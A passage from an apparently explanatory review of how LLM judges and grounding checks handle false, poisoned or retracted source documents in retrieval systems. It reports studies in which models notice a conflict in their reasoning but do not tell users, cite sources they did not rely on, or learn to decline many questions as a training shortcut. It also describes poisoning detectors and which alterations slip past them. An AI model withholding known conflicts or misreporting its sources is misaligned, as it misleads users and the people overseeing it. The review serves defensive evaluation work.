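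This also casts some doubt on the very low precision measured in SPOT. Son and colleagues counted every reported problem that was not on their list as false. Their case studies suggested that the models rarely found real errors outside the list, but if other fields resemble AI research, some of the reports counted as false may have been correct.

The reply is partly right, but the flag is still not a good way to find papers that readers should not rely on. If nearly all papers contain a real mistake, finding one barely helps to identify those that are fraudulent or badly wrong. With Bianchi and colleagues' checker, a flag for any mistake has a likelihood ratio of at most 1/0.992, or about 1.01.

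Counting only the more serious mistakes helps. The checker reported a potentially substantive mistake, meaning one that could change a result or mislead a typical reader, in 24% to 36% of papers, depending on where they appeared. That raises the highest possible likelihood ratio to between 2.8 and 4.2. The true value is probably lower, because the checker found only 60% of the errors researchers planted in a separate test.

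A judge is more useful if it reports where the error is, because someone can then check the error and see whether the answer relies on that part of the paper. In one of Bianchi and colleagues' examples, a paper said a dataset had 30 million pairs of items, when it had about 0.3 million. The checker could not search the web, so the right figure must have come from its training.

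## Grounding checks when a retrieved document is false

A grounding check gives a judge more information than it would get from a single paper alone. It catches many answers that misreport their documents, but it also passes an answer that accurately repeats a false document.

### What a judge gains from seeing the source

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested judges with and without the source material an answer was supposed to respect, such as retrieved passages. A "blind" judge sees the answer, a list of error types to look for, and sometimes the question. An "informed" judge also sees the source. The model and the rest of its instructions stay the same, so the source should account for any difference.

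In one example, a user asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages and replied that they did not contain enough information to answer. The blind judge found nothing wrong in three runs, because the answer reads like sensible caution. When given the passages, the same judge pointed out that one gives a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

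The clearest results come from LLM-AggreFact, a collection of claims that people have labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. Kumar and colleagues gave 1,100 of these claims to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and measured balanced accuracy:

Balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of unsupported claims flagged + share of supported claims left alone)

The three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document, where guessing scores 0.5, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Opus costs 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini Flash, but using a more expensive judge did not make up for the missing document. Providing the document also reduced false alarms on supported claims from 43% to 15%.

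The benefit was much smaller in some other tests. On dialogue, the source raised balanced accuracy only from 0.614 to 0.639, and on summaries of long documents from 0.689 to 0.700. The judge was worse with the source at finding errors in translations from English into two other languages.

The measured benefit of giving a judge the source can also depend on how researchers count the errors it finds. In RAGTruth, a set of RAG answers in which people marked the errors, the source seemed to raise the share of errors found from 65% to 91%. That count used a small language model to match the judge's complaints to the marked errors. When Kumar and colleagues instead counted any complaint that quoted the marked text, the judge found 95% of the errors without the source and 92% with it. LLM-AggreFact avoids this problem because each claim has its own label.

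Kumar and colleagues wrote down 83 predictions before running the experiments to test them. Of the 81 they tested, 32 met the numerical threshold set in advance and 50 went in the predicted direction. Most of the precise predictions, which came from a theory of how machines regulate themselves, failed. The predicted gap between blind and informed judges held up, so the failures count against the theory more than against that result. The team kept the predictions in a private repository, so outsiders cannot confirm when it wrote them.

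In one of the failed tests, the judge was given only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text, and kept 98% of the recall (the share of errors found) that it had with the whole source. The test failed because false alarms rose slightly, from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer. A developer could still save money by giving a judge only the closest sentences, but for a retracted paper, those sentences would probably not include the retraction stamp.

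The judge also needs the right document. When Kumar and colleagues gave it a source of the same length from the same kind of task, but for a different question, it made 20.9 false complaints per error-free answer, compared with 12.4 with no source and 7.5 with the right one. The substitute document was irrelevant rather than false, but the result suggests that a judge will check an answer against whatever document it receives.

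### Why a false document passes

An answer taken from a false document matches that document, as in the fictional blood-pressure trial, so the judge has no mismatch to flag. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (Yigit-Sert, 2026) gives an example from a real test. When a model was asked how many neurons the human brain contains, it answered from memory with the accepted estimate of about 86 billion. Given three false passages, it answered about 97 billion.

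Yigit-Sert did not calculate a faithfulness score for this answer, but the passages support its only claim, so it would score 1/1, or 1.0. The correct answer, 86 billion, would score 0/1, or 0, if none of the passages mentions that figure. A more capable judge would not fix this, because both scores are correct under the metric. The metric only compares the answer with the passages, so changing 86 to 97 in both does not change the score.

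Giri, Hasan and colleagues (2026) make the same argument about current metrics in *Trustworthy RAG*, with some evidence. In their main test, a check of whether the retrieved documents supported the answer, used alone, caught none of 15 poisoned cases.

Language models can recognise when an answer endorses a false claim if they are told which claim is false. In *Cordon-MAS* (2026), a study of defences against poisoning, a model given this information agreed with the majority of three human raters on 98 of 100 answers. Developers rarely know which claim is false, and if they did, they could remove the document.

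A false document can do more damage if the system revises its answers in response to the judge. Suppose a system ignores the false passages and answers 86 billion. The judge would report the number as unsupported, and the system might change it to 97 billion. Kumar and colleagues showed that mistaken complaints can make answers worse, though they did not test revision with a false source. In a test of following instructions, models initially met 84% of the requirements, but only 70% after revising in response to a judge that could not see the instructions. Models told to revise without any feedback reached 87%.

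### High and low faithfulness scores

A system can get a high faithfulness score without any documents. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Bal and Puhan, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on 250 biomedical questions and scored the answers with the DeepEval toolkit. Average faithfulness was between 0.893 and 0.902 with retrieved passages, depending on the search method, and 0.978 without them. The answers' relevance to the question fell from at least 0.658 with passages to 0.287 without, so the higher faithfulness score did not reflect better answers.

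Bal and Puhan call the 0.978 a measurement artefact. DeepEval's score counts a claim as faithful if no document contradicts it, so claims pass by default when there are no documents. The Ragas formula instead requires support for each claim, so it should score answers given without documents close to zero.

The two versions also treat a retraction warning differently. Ragas penalises it, as the blood-pressure example showed. Under DeepEval's rule, the warning should not lower the score, because an old copy of a paper does not contradict the claim that the journal has retracted it. But the warning would not raise the score either, since an otherwise faithful answer would score 1.0 with or without it.

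Low scores are also hard to interpret. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), Ragas scored all 20 answers in a small test below 1, although the author had judged five of them free of added claims. Its verdicts matched the author's on 15 of the 20, the same result as flagging every answer. Ragas counted advice, arithmetic on supplied figures and "I don't have that information" as unsupported. The arithmetic, at least, would meet Rashkin and colleagues' definition of attribution.

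A system may also get a low score because it answers well from memory. For *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (Michaels and Johnson, 2026), the researchers compared several systems on 47 scientific queries, each with ten documents. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 led the main comparisons with hidden reference answers, but their faithfulness scores were only 0.559 and 0.553. Two systems built on a smaller model, Gemma 4 31B, scored 0.741 and 0.784. Michaels and Johnson think that the stronger models identified the right documents but then answered mostly from training. (They used a single judge and did not check it against human ratings.)

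A model that answers from memory instead of the retrieved documents gets a low faithfulness score whether the documents are true or false. This behaviour is a fault if the documents are right and the model's memory is wrong, but it is what a user would want if the documents are false. *Trust or Abstain?* (2026) separates these cases with two measures. Context faithfulness is a system's accuracy on questions where the model's own answer would be wrong and the documents lead to the right one. Knowledge faithfulness is how often the system keeps a correct answer when the documents would mislead it. Both measures require the correct answers in advance, so they are useful for testing a system before release but not for judging a live answer.

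Training a model to score well on faithfulness may make it more dependent on its documents. In *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026), a common training method made Llama models copy more of the source text on every dataset. Qwen models trained the same way learned a different shortcut, declining to answer 44% to 76% of the questions in the two hardest datasets. Copying prevents misreporting, but it also passes any error in the copied text to the user word for word.

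### How often systems repeat misleading documents

The weakness of grounding checks would matter less if systems usually rejected false documents by themselves. Yigit-Sert tested this with 100 questions about common misconceptions. GPT-4o answered 74 of them correctly from memory, and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B answered about half. Each model then answered again with three passages, either from Wikipedia or deliberately false. The table shows how often a model gave a wrong answer to a question it had previously got right.

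| Passages supplied | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Three from Wikipedia | 37.8% | 41.7% |
| Two from Wikipedia, one false | 41.9% | 47.9% |
| One from Wikipedia, two false | 45.9% | 58.3% |
| Three false | 56.8% | 56.3% |

The values in the first row are surprisingly high, which Yigit-Sert suggests may be because the automatically selected Wikipedia passages were incomplete or slightly off topic. The false passages therefore account for an increase of only 19 percentage points for GPT-4o and 15 for Llama, not the full 56%.

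The wrong answers also became more assertive. On a scale from 0 (hedged) to 2 (definite), they averaged about 1.6 points higher with three false passages than with three from Wikipedia. Yigit-Sert assigned these ratings by hand, but a gap that large is hard to dismiss. A judge should therefore not take a confident tone as a sign that the sources are good.

Misleading documents can leave a system worse off than no documents. In *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026), a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, searched for answers to questions that require several facts. Its score for overlap with the correct answer was 44.8 out of 100 with the right passages and 22.3 with none. The score fell to 9.5 with passages on a related topic that did not contain the answer.

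Kumar and colleagues also found that one of two models did worse with false information than with none. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 94.8% of questions correctly with true background information, 44.6% with none and 32.8% when a plausible false answer replaced the true information. Llama-3.1-8B did slightly better with the false answer (35.8%) than with nothing (31.6%), perhaps because it could answer so few questions without help.

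Good evidence can repair much of the damage. When Zhang and colleagues misled the model at first but let later searches return the right passages, its score recovered to 39.1. This is encouraging for an isolated false document in a large, mostly sound collection, but less so for a retracted paper whose finding is repeated in related papers, because further searches may only return more support for it.

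### Models that notice a conflict and do not mention it

*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these tests, in which 14 models with a web search tool were asked 418 factual questions. The researchers changed the search results to include a plausible wrong answer, such as the name of a former German chancellor in place of the current one. The models adopted the wrong answer 68.0% of the time overall, and 56.4% of the time on questions they could answer correctly without searching.

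For instance, all 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several named Albert II after reading altered search results. Less plausible changes misled the models less often, but they still adopted an unrelated value, such as "11" for the name of the chancellor, in 12.6% of cases.

Stronger models did somewhat better. Yang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 on some of the questions, and each adopted the false answer about half the time. On questions they had answered correctly without searching, they did so 33.3% to 40.0% of the time.

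Users would seldom have learned from the answers that anything was wrong. Across web search and a second tool that runs calculations, models included a warning in only 4.2% of the answers in which they adopted false content. One model, Muse Glimmer, gave many of these warnings, and without it the figure is 1.5%.

Some models mention a conflict in their reasoning but leave it out of their answers. When Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite adopted a false search result, the available summaries of its reasoning mentioned a conflict in 62.8% of cases, but none of the corresponding answers warned the user. One of the Qwen models mentioned a conflict in 59.3% of such cases. A judge that reads only the final answer would miss these conflicts, so developers who can see a system's reasoning should probably pass it to the judge. This would help less with GPT-5.4 mini, which mentioned a conflict in only 14.6% of cases.

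Instructions to be careful reduced adoption modestly. Across six models, an instruction to check conflicting results with further searches reduced it from 75.4% to 70.0%. An instruction to compare the results with what the models already knew reduced it to 67.6%, but also lowered accuracy with correct search results from 94.2% to 90.9%. Labelling the results as unreliable helped about as much as the instruction to search further.

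These models were answering questions. Judging answers is easier in one respect, because a developer can directly ask the judge whether the documents conflict with what it learned in training. But for many retracted papers there will be no conflict. A model may have learned about Laika, but it is unlikely to have independent information about how many patients took part in a particular drug trial.

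### Detectors that look for poisoned documents

Since a test of support cannot expose a false document, some researchers have built detectors that look for other signs of poisoning. Giri and colleagues' evaluation agent, a program that sits between the document search and the user, combines three scores between 0 and 1 into a "Trust Index":

*T* = 0.4*F* + 0.35*C* + 0.25(1 − *P*)

*F* measures how well the documents support the answer, *C* how well the documents agree with one another, and *P* how likely it is that somebody has poisoned them. The agent estimates *P* from suspicious phrases, odd formatting, contradictions within or between documents, and documents unusually far in meaning from the rest. If *P* is above 0.7, the agent lowers *T* further, by up to 40%. It flags any case where *T* is below 0.5.

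The researchers tested the agent on TruthfulQA, the set of questions about misconceptions that Yigit-Sert also used. Each test had 15 poisoned cases and 85 clean ones. The counts below are calculated from the published rates for answers written by Llama 3.3 70B.

| Kind of poisoning | Poisoned cases caught (of 15) | False alarms (of 85) |
|---|---|---|
| Overt instruction to the model | 15 | 1 |
| Added statement that contradicts the document | 8 | 1 |
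| Misleading qualifications | 3 | 0 |
| Changed names or numbers | 0 | 0 |
| Mixture of all four | 6 | 0 |

The agent catches poisoning that leaves visible traces in the text but misses changes to the facts themselves. The exact rates are uncertain because there were so few poisoned cases. The agent may also have missed some cases because the system never retrieved the altered document. Giri and colleagues say that better settings would not fix the weakness, because a document with a changed number can read exactly like the original. Detecting the change would require knowledge from outside the documents.

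False alarms depended heavily on which model wrote the answers. Qwen 3.5 35B tends to hedge and to open with phrases such as "Based on the provided context", which lower the support score. With Qwen, the agent wrongly flagged 21 to 23 of the 85 clean cases (about a quarter) and caught 7 to 9 of the 15 poisoned ones. At those rates, if one case in a hundred were poisoned, about 98% of flags would be false. Adjusting the threshold for each model reduces the problem but does not remove it.

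The agent also did poorly on FEVER, a set of claims for fact-checking. It was right in 73% of cases, but would have been right in 85% if it had trusted every document.

In a separate test on 40 rules for writing secure software, the agent did catch 7 of 12 changed names and numbers, but it also raised 17 false alarms in 68 clean cases. Giri and colleagues attribute the catches to the other rules in the collection, which disagreed with the altered ones. A collection can expose a false fact in this way only if it also contains the true one.

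A different approach looks inside the model that writes the answer. As a language model produces each word, it gives different amounts of weight, called attention, to different parts of its input. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Bites*, found that this attention tends to concentrate on poisoned documents. They measure the concentration with entropy, where *w*ₖ is document *k*'s share of the attention:

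*H* = −Σ *w*ₖ log *w*ₖ

If five documents each get a fifth of the attention, *H* is about 1.61. If two of them get 40% each and the other three split the remaining 20% evenly, *H* falls to about 1.27. Ren and colleagues' detector, D-SCAN, uses *H* and related measures to classify each answer as clean or poisoned.

The detector D-SCAN was tested on three sets of questions, with two of the five retrieved documents replaced by poisoned ones in half of the cases. Given one clean and one poisoned case, it rated the poisoned case as more suspicious between 83% and 93% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It also worked when the poisoned documents did not change the answer.

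Ren and colleagues do not report a false-alarm rate, but they do report an F1 score of 0.78 to 0.86. F1 combines the share of poisoned cases caught with the share of flags that are right. If D-SCAN raised false alarms and missed poisoned cases equally often, it would have wrongly flagged 14% to 22% of the clean cases, which would be too many for a system in which poisoning is rare.

The researchers also tested language models as detectors without special training. On the same ranking measure, Llama-3.1-8B scored 53% to 54%, little better than guessing. Qwen2.5-7B scored 79% to 85%, but larger Qwen models did worse, and the largest scored 54% to 57%. A developer therefore cannot assume that a bigger judge will be better at recognising a poisoned document.

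### A retracted paper that reads normally

None of these researchers tested their detectors on retracted papers, but it is fairly clear from their methods what would happen. The fictional blood-pressure trial with invented patients can serve as an example, if we assume that the other retrieved papers report similar results.

The trial's text would contain no instructions to a language model, no strange formatting and, if the fraud was competent, no contradictions. It would be about the same subject as its neighbours, so it would not be an outlier. If support and agreement both scored 0.9 and the estimated chance of poisoning was 0.1, the Trust Index would be:

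*T* = 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.9

This is far above the threshold of 0.5. With the same support and agreement, the agent would flag the answer only if its estimate of poisoning rose above about 0.91. Developers could add "retracted" to the list of suspicious phrases, which would be easy and worth doing, but it would help only when the retrieved passage carries the label.

Attention would probably not reveal that the trial is fraudulent either. D-SCAN was trained on documents written to dominate a model's answer, whereas someone who fabricates a trial writes for journal editors and doctors. The trial might still attract most of the attention if it were the only retrieved paper that answered the question, but so would a sound trial. The three sets of test questions all require facts from several documents, so attention is normally spread evenly. D-SCAN might well raise more false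 alarms on questions that a single paper can answer.

Yang and colleagues found a more direct internal signal. A simple classifier using the internal activity of three models could almost perfectly distinguish correct results of a calculation from altered ones, even though the models often accepted both. But a model can often estimate the result of a calculation itself, and it can't check the results of a trial that way.

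Contradiction between documents is the most promising of these signals, because a fraudulent finding is sometimes at odds with honest research. But it can fail, as in the codeine case, where the infant's reported morphine level was far higher than that of newborns who receive morphine for pain. A specialist would find that suspicious, but the two figures describe different babies, so they do not contradict each other. The 2018 European review printed both figures together, so a detector that retrieved the review alongside the original report would have found two documents in agreement.

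Disagreement with the other retrieved documents can even cast suspicion on the wrong one. Paper-mill articles cluster by subject, so a search about a particular microRNA might return four of them and one legitimate study that found no effect, in which case the legitimate study would be the one that disagrees with the rest.

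## Testing whether an answer depends on a bad source

When a judge finds that a journal has retracted one of the retrieved papers, it still has to determine whether the answer depends on that paper. The answer's citations are unreliable evidence of this, because language models cite papers they did not use and leave out papers they did.

### Citing a source and using it

A grounding check can confirm that a cited document supports a claim, but the model may have taken the claim from somewhere else. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalization in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, meaning that the model arrives at an answer first and then cites a document that seems to fit. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations were to documents the model had not genuinely relied on.

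*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. The model answered a question from five passages and cited one for each sentence. The researchers then copied four words from the answer into a passage the model had not cited for that sentence, and asked again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, citing an article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary.

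The citation moved to the altered passage for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and for 3% on a set drawn from other web pages. These rates are not comparable with the 57% from the earlier test, which used a different model and counted only answers that repeated the planted words. Because the passages were altered, the rates show how easily matching words attract a citation, not how many ordinary citations are wrong. Three search models trained from Qwen2.5-7B with rewards for correct answers did no better.

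Models also use sources without mentioning them. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied a model that forecasts events from retrieved news articles. They removed the articles one at a time, and 460 removals moved the forecast probability by more than five percentage points. In 107 of these cases (23%), the model's written reasoning changed no more than it normally does between runs. Some of the shifts may be noise, since each forecast was an average of only three runs. The model usually did mention fabricated articles. When the researchers added one to each of 489 questions, the model adopted and cited it in 81% of cases, and adopted it without mentioning it in only 2.5%.

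*ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) sorts retrieved documents by whether the answer cites them and whether removing them changes the answer. In one example, seven uncited documents influenced the answer, while a cited one had little effect. However, the cutoff for influence is normally the median of the ten documents' scores, so about half would count as influential whatever the model did.

A judge that checks only the cited papers for retractions will miss a retracted paper that influenced the answer but was not cited. It will also wrongly flag an answer that cites a retracted paper but does not depend on it.

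### The removal test

The removal test compares the probability of the same answer with and without a source. It is a form of context attribution, which means tracing an answer to the parts of the supplied text that led the model to write it. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, measure the effect as a drop in log-probability:

*D*(*s*) = log *P*(*R* | *C*, *Q*) − log *P*(*R* | *C* without *s*, *Q*)

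Here *R* is the answer, *Q* the question, *C* the retrieved documents and *s* the source under test. If the model gives the answer a probability of 0.8 with the source and 0.2 without it, *D* is log 4, or about 1.39. If the probability falls only from 0.8 to 0.78, *D* is about 0.03. A long answer has a tiny probability with or without the source, but *D* depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. The same test works for a single sentence of an answer.

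The test requires probabilities from the model that wrote the answer, so a judge that receives only the finished text cannot run it. If those probabilities are unavailable, a developer can generate the answer again without the source and compare the two versions, ideally over several runs.

A system that searches in several steps needs a longer test, because a document may influence the next search without appearing in the answer. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) describes deleting one document from one search's results and replaying every later step.

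Removing each source in turn, known as leave-one-out, takes one extra run of the model per source. ContextCite needs fewer runs for long texts. It removes random groups of sentences, records how the answer's probability changes, and fits a weight to each sentence. A small number of runs is enough because a statement usually depends on only a handful of sentences. In one example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues used 32 runs for a text of 98 sentences.

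Reading the model's attention while it writes takes even less compute. In *OmniTrace*, Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with others on 400 questions, each with 15 quotes from a long document. To score a method, they hid the two quotes it ranked highest and measured how much further the answer's log-probability per token fell than when they hid two random quotes. For single sentences, they hid one quote.

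| Method | Extra runs per question | Extra drop, whole answer | Extra drop, single sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity between answer and quote | 0 | 0.216 | 0.216 |
| Asking the model to cite its sources | 1 | 0.184 | 0.349 |
| Attention (OmniTrace) | 0 | 0.351 | 0.376 |
| Leave-one-out | 16 | 0.368 | 0.404 |
| ContextCite | 33 | 0.389 | 0.397 |

Attention achieved 95% of leave-one-out's effect on whole answers without any extra runs. The model's own citations were poor for whole answers but fairly good for single sentences. These results come from Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the model Yan and colleagues used to choose their settings. On another model, MiniCPM-o 4.5, the same settings scored 0.105 for whole answers, compared with 0.432 after the researchers fitted the attention weights to removal data. A developer would therefore need to check an attention method against real removals before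 trusting it on a new model.

All of these methods can fail if the model learned the source's content in training, because it can still use that content after the document is deleted from the input. A low score can mean that the source is irrelevant or that the model had already learned its content. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, trained models on some passages and not others, then tested whether the scores from four attribution methods could tell the two kinds apart. The best result was 52% correct, compared with 50% for guessing.

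If a model learned a false finding from a retracted paper during training, removing the retrieved copy may leave the answer unchanged, even though the answer still comes from that paper. This is a serious problem, since Gracia estimated that about one in three retracted papers was in a public training collection.

### Two reviews and one retracted trial

The removal test works best when a claim has only one source. Many poisoned passages are probably the only source of their claims, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that ContextCite consistently identified poisoned passages. A retracted trial is less often the only source, because reviews repeat its results.

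Suppose somebody asks whether a drug lowers blood pressure. The system retrieves two reviews, A and B, and answers yes. Both reviews take this conclusion from the same trial, which a journal has since retracted. The system did not retrieve the trial, and neither review has been retracted. The probabilities below are invented.

| Reviews supplied | Probability of the answer | Drop in log-probability |
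|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.90 | None |
| B only | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| A only | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Neither | 0.10 | 2.20 |

Removing either review hardly changes the answer, because the other still supports it. A judge that tests the reviews one at a time would conclude that the answer depends on neither. Removing both shows that the answer has no other support.

The same thing happens with real documents. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examines questions about long reports, in which a figure often appears several times. One survey report gives the share of voters who saw more mudslinging than in past elections (92%) in both a chart and a sentence on pages 7 and 34. The researchers gave four models pages containing such repeated facts and covered the place that the benchmark lists as the source. Between 76% and 94% of previously correct answers stayed correct. When the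 researchers covered every known copy, only 20% to 53% did. The samples were small, at 25 to 32 questions per model, but the effect was large in all four models.

One remedy is to share the credit between overlapping sources. The Shapley value, from game theory, is the average difference a source makes when the sources are added one by one in every possible order. Review A adds about 2.18 if it comes first and 0.02 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 1.10. Review B has the same value, so neither review looks irrelevant any more.

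The exact calculation requires a result for every combination of sources, which is more than a million results for twenty documents. *MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025) presents a shortcut that uses less than 6% of the tokens and agrees well with human labels of which sources are relevant. A language model rates how well each source supports each point in the answer, so the system doesn't have to be rerun. But this measures support, much as a grounding check does, and cannot show which sources the system used.

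Even exact Shapley values would not show that A and B rest on the same trial, because two reviews of separate trials could produce the same numbers. To detect this, a judge needs a record of which earlier studies each document's claims come from. It can then find all the retrieved documents that rest on the retracted trial and remove them together. If the system had also retrieved a third review, based on other trials, the probability might fall only to 0.86, and the answer would stand.

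Without the lineage, the judge would have to guess which documents to remove together. Twenty documents make 190 possible pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and removing many of those groups would change the answer for reasons unrelated to the retraction. Searching for repeated text would identify only some of the related documents. Yuan and colleagues' program for finding copies of a fact located about half of the pages that contained a copy, and two reviews can rest on the same trial without sharing a sentence.

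Reference lists are a useful start, but a review may cite a trial only to explain why it excluded that trial. A page may also repeat a trial's result without citing the trial, as the nutrition shop's page did with the falsified omega-3 trial.

Removing whole reviews is also rather crude. If a review combines twenty trials and one is retracted, deleting the review discards nineteen sound trials. Recalculating the review's result without the retracted trial would be better.

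### Removing retracted trials from meta-analyses

Medical researchers have tested by hand, on a large scale, whether results depend on retracted trials. A meta-analysis combines the results of several studies into one estimate, and a systematic review often contains several meta-analyses. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) started with 1,330 retracted randomised trials in the VITALITY study, published in *The BMJ* as *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*. They found 847 systematic reviews that had included results from these trials in 4,095 meta-analyses. They reproduced 3,902 of the original results exactly or almost exactly, then recalculated each one without the retracted trials.

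| Change after removing the retracted trials | Share of meta-analyses | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the effect | 8.4% | 6.8% to 10.1% |
| Statistical significance | 16.0% | 14.2% to 17.9% |
| Either of these | 20.6% | 18.5% to 22.8% |
| Both of these | 3.9% | 2.5% to 5.2% |
| Size of the effect, by more than half | 15.7% | 13.5% to 17.9% |

In one meta-analysis of two fertility drugs, letrozole and clomiphene, four trials together showed no clear difference in the number of dominant follicles (−0.40, confidence interval −1.68 to 0.89). Removing the one retracted trial left a small but clear difference in the opposite direction (0.20, confidence interval 0.17 to 0.23). The odds that removing retracted trials would change the direction of a result were 2.6 times as high in meta-analyses with ten studies as in those with twenty or more.

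Some of the changes are small. A result can lose significance because its *p*-value moves from just below 0.05 to just above it, and removing any trial, even a sound one, leaves less data. Xu and colleagues did not remove sound trials for comparison, so the 16.0% cannot all be attributed to bad data. In 5% of the 4,095 meta-analyses, every trial had been retracted, so removing them left no result. Xu and colleagues treat this as a special case of a changed result.

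The study gives separate figures for how much trials retracted for data problems and trials retracted for other reasons distorted results. However, the figures for other reasons, including the confidence intervals, are identical to those for outcomes that measure a treatment's benefits, which looks like a copying error.

Earlier studies had mixed findings on how much removing retracted papers changes the results of meta-analyses. *The relationship between methodological quality and the use of retracted publications* describes one study of 229 meta-analyses that found no significant change, and another in which the results of more than half of 22 meta-analyses changed. VITALITY is much larger than either study.

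The study also suggests that the example of the two reviews is realistic. The 847 reviews drew on 312 of the retracted trials, an average of nearly three reviews per trial. About 38% of the reviews were published after at least one of their trials had been retracted. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* reports that only 5% of reviews were corrected after a retraction.

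About 79% of the meta-analyses kept both their direction and their significance without the retracted trials, which may be the most important result for a judge. A judge that rejected every conclusion based partly on a retracted trial would often reject conclusions that the remaining trials still support.

### Asking a model to reconsider

A developer who cannot recalculate a result might tell the model about the retraction and ask it to answer again. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) tested how well ten open-weight models, with between 4 and 32 billion parameters, do this on logical puzzles.

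In the simplest task, the model must choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody has priority, the one with the highest score. The researchers tell it that B has priority, and it chooses B. They then withdraw that statement and repeat the question. The answer should stay the same in the half of cases where B also has the highest score, and change in the half where another candidate does.

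The other tasks came from existing benchmarks. bAbI requires tracking changing situations in short texts, while FOLIO and ProofWriter require drawing conclusions from stated facts and rules. The table gives average accuracy, first when the models answered directly and then when they wrote a brief reason before answering.

| Task | Before withdrawal | Answer should stay, direct | Answer should change, direct | Answer should stay, with reason | Answer should change, with reason |
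|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | 100.0% | 46.7% | 93.1% | 74.5% | 91.8% |
| bAbI | 76.1% | 64.5% | 56.4% | 79.8% | 80.1% |
| FOLIO | 63.1% | 30.9% | 81.3% | 53.5% | 80.9% |
| ProofWriter | 52.7% | 28.6% | 42.3% | 41.2% | 58.4% |

On the priority task, the models often abandoned an answer that was still correct. Their 93.1% accuracy when the answer should change is therefore less impressive than it looks, since a habit of dropping B would help in those cases. In some written reasons, the model responded to the withdrawal of a candidate's priority by excluding that candidate altogether and comparing only the other two. This is like treating the retraction of a drug trial as evidence that the drug does not work.

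Accuracy varied widely between models, and larger models were not always more accurate. When the answer should have stayed the same, Llama-3.1-8B got 91.1% of the priority questions right, Qwen3-4B 29.2% and the larger Qwen3-14B 17.1%.

Telling five of the models to review the remaining evidence raised their accuracy by an average of only 3.2 percentage points when the answer should stay the same, compared with 1.4 points for a general instruction to be accurate. Training on the same kind of task raised accuracy by 32 to 53 points. But training on the priority task raised accuracy on the other three tasks by only 2 to 6 points, so the models may have learned that task more than the general skill.

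Telling the model to reconsider is therefore a poor substitute for the removal test. A developer can instead delete the affected documents and ask the question again in a new session, where the model sees neither the withdrawn evidence nor its earlier answer. Ordinary software can also track the reasons for a conclusion. Park and colleagues cite Jon Doyle's 1979 truth maintenance system, which records the justifications for each belief as assumptions change. Using this kind of record, a program can check whether a conclusion has other support before dropping it.

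If the puzzle results carry over to medicine, they are worrying. On three of the four tasks, the models did worse when the conclusion still held without the bad source, and VITALITY suggests that this is usually the case in medicine. But the puzzles are only an indirect guide, because they state all the relevant facts and rules, and each has one correct answer. In a meta-analysis, the remaining trials may support the same conclusion with less certainty, so the right response may be to keep the conclusion but express it more cautiously. A model may also have learned about the drug in training, whereas it can have no prior information about an invented candidate B.

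Withdrawing a premise in a puzzle also removes exactly one fact, whereas a retraction notice often leaves it unclear which findings to discard.

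## A judge given an incomplete record of replaced documents

A retraction notice settles a paper's status if the judge learns of it, even when the notice is vague about the findings. A developer can look up each cited paper in a record of retractions and add the result to the judge's input, but such records have gaps. Shah and colleagues tested how judges handle these gaps, using internet standards instead of research papers.

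### Forty-eight replaced documents

The Internet Engineering Task Force publishes technical standards and guidance for the internet as numbered documents called RFCs (Requests for Comments). Some RFCs replace older ones, and the official index lists each replacement. Shah and colleagues drew 48 straightforward replacements at random from this index. For each, they asked which document specified a topic on a certain date and wrote matched answers for a judge to check.

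| The answer cites | Date in the question | Is it correct? | Bad habit it would expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old RFC | After the replacement | No | Missing outdated citations |
| The new RFC | After the replacement | Yes | Objecting to everything |
| The old RFC | Before the replacement | Yes | Objecting to old documents whatever the date |
| Another old RFC, which a newer one updates but does not replace | After the update | Yes | Objecting to any document that has a newer relative |

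One of the 48 replacements concerns RFC 6312, a guide to running mobile networks on IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses. It appeared in July 2011, and RFC 6342 replaced it a month later under the same title. The question asks which document specifies this topic as of 1 October 2026, and the answer names RFC 6312, which is wrong. (The same answer would have been right for about a month in 2011.)

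The judge receives the question, the answer, and the title, date and abstract of both RFCs. The researchers removed any sentence in the abstracts that mentioned the replacement. In this case the two abstracts are identical, so a judge can infer from this and the dates that the later RFC probably replaced the earlier one.

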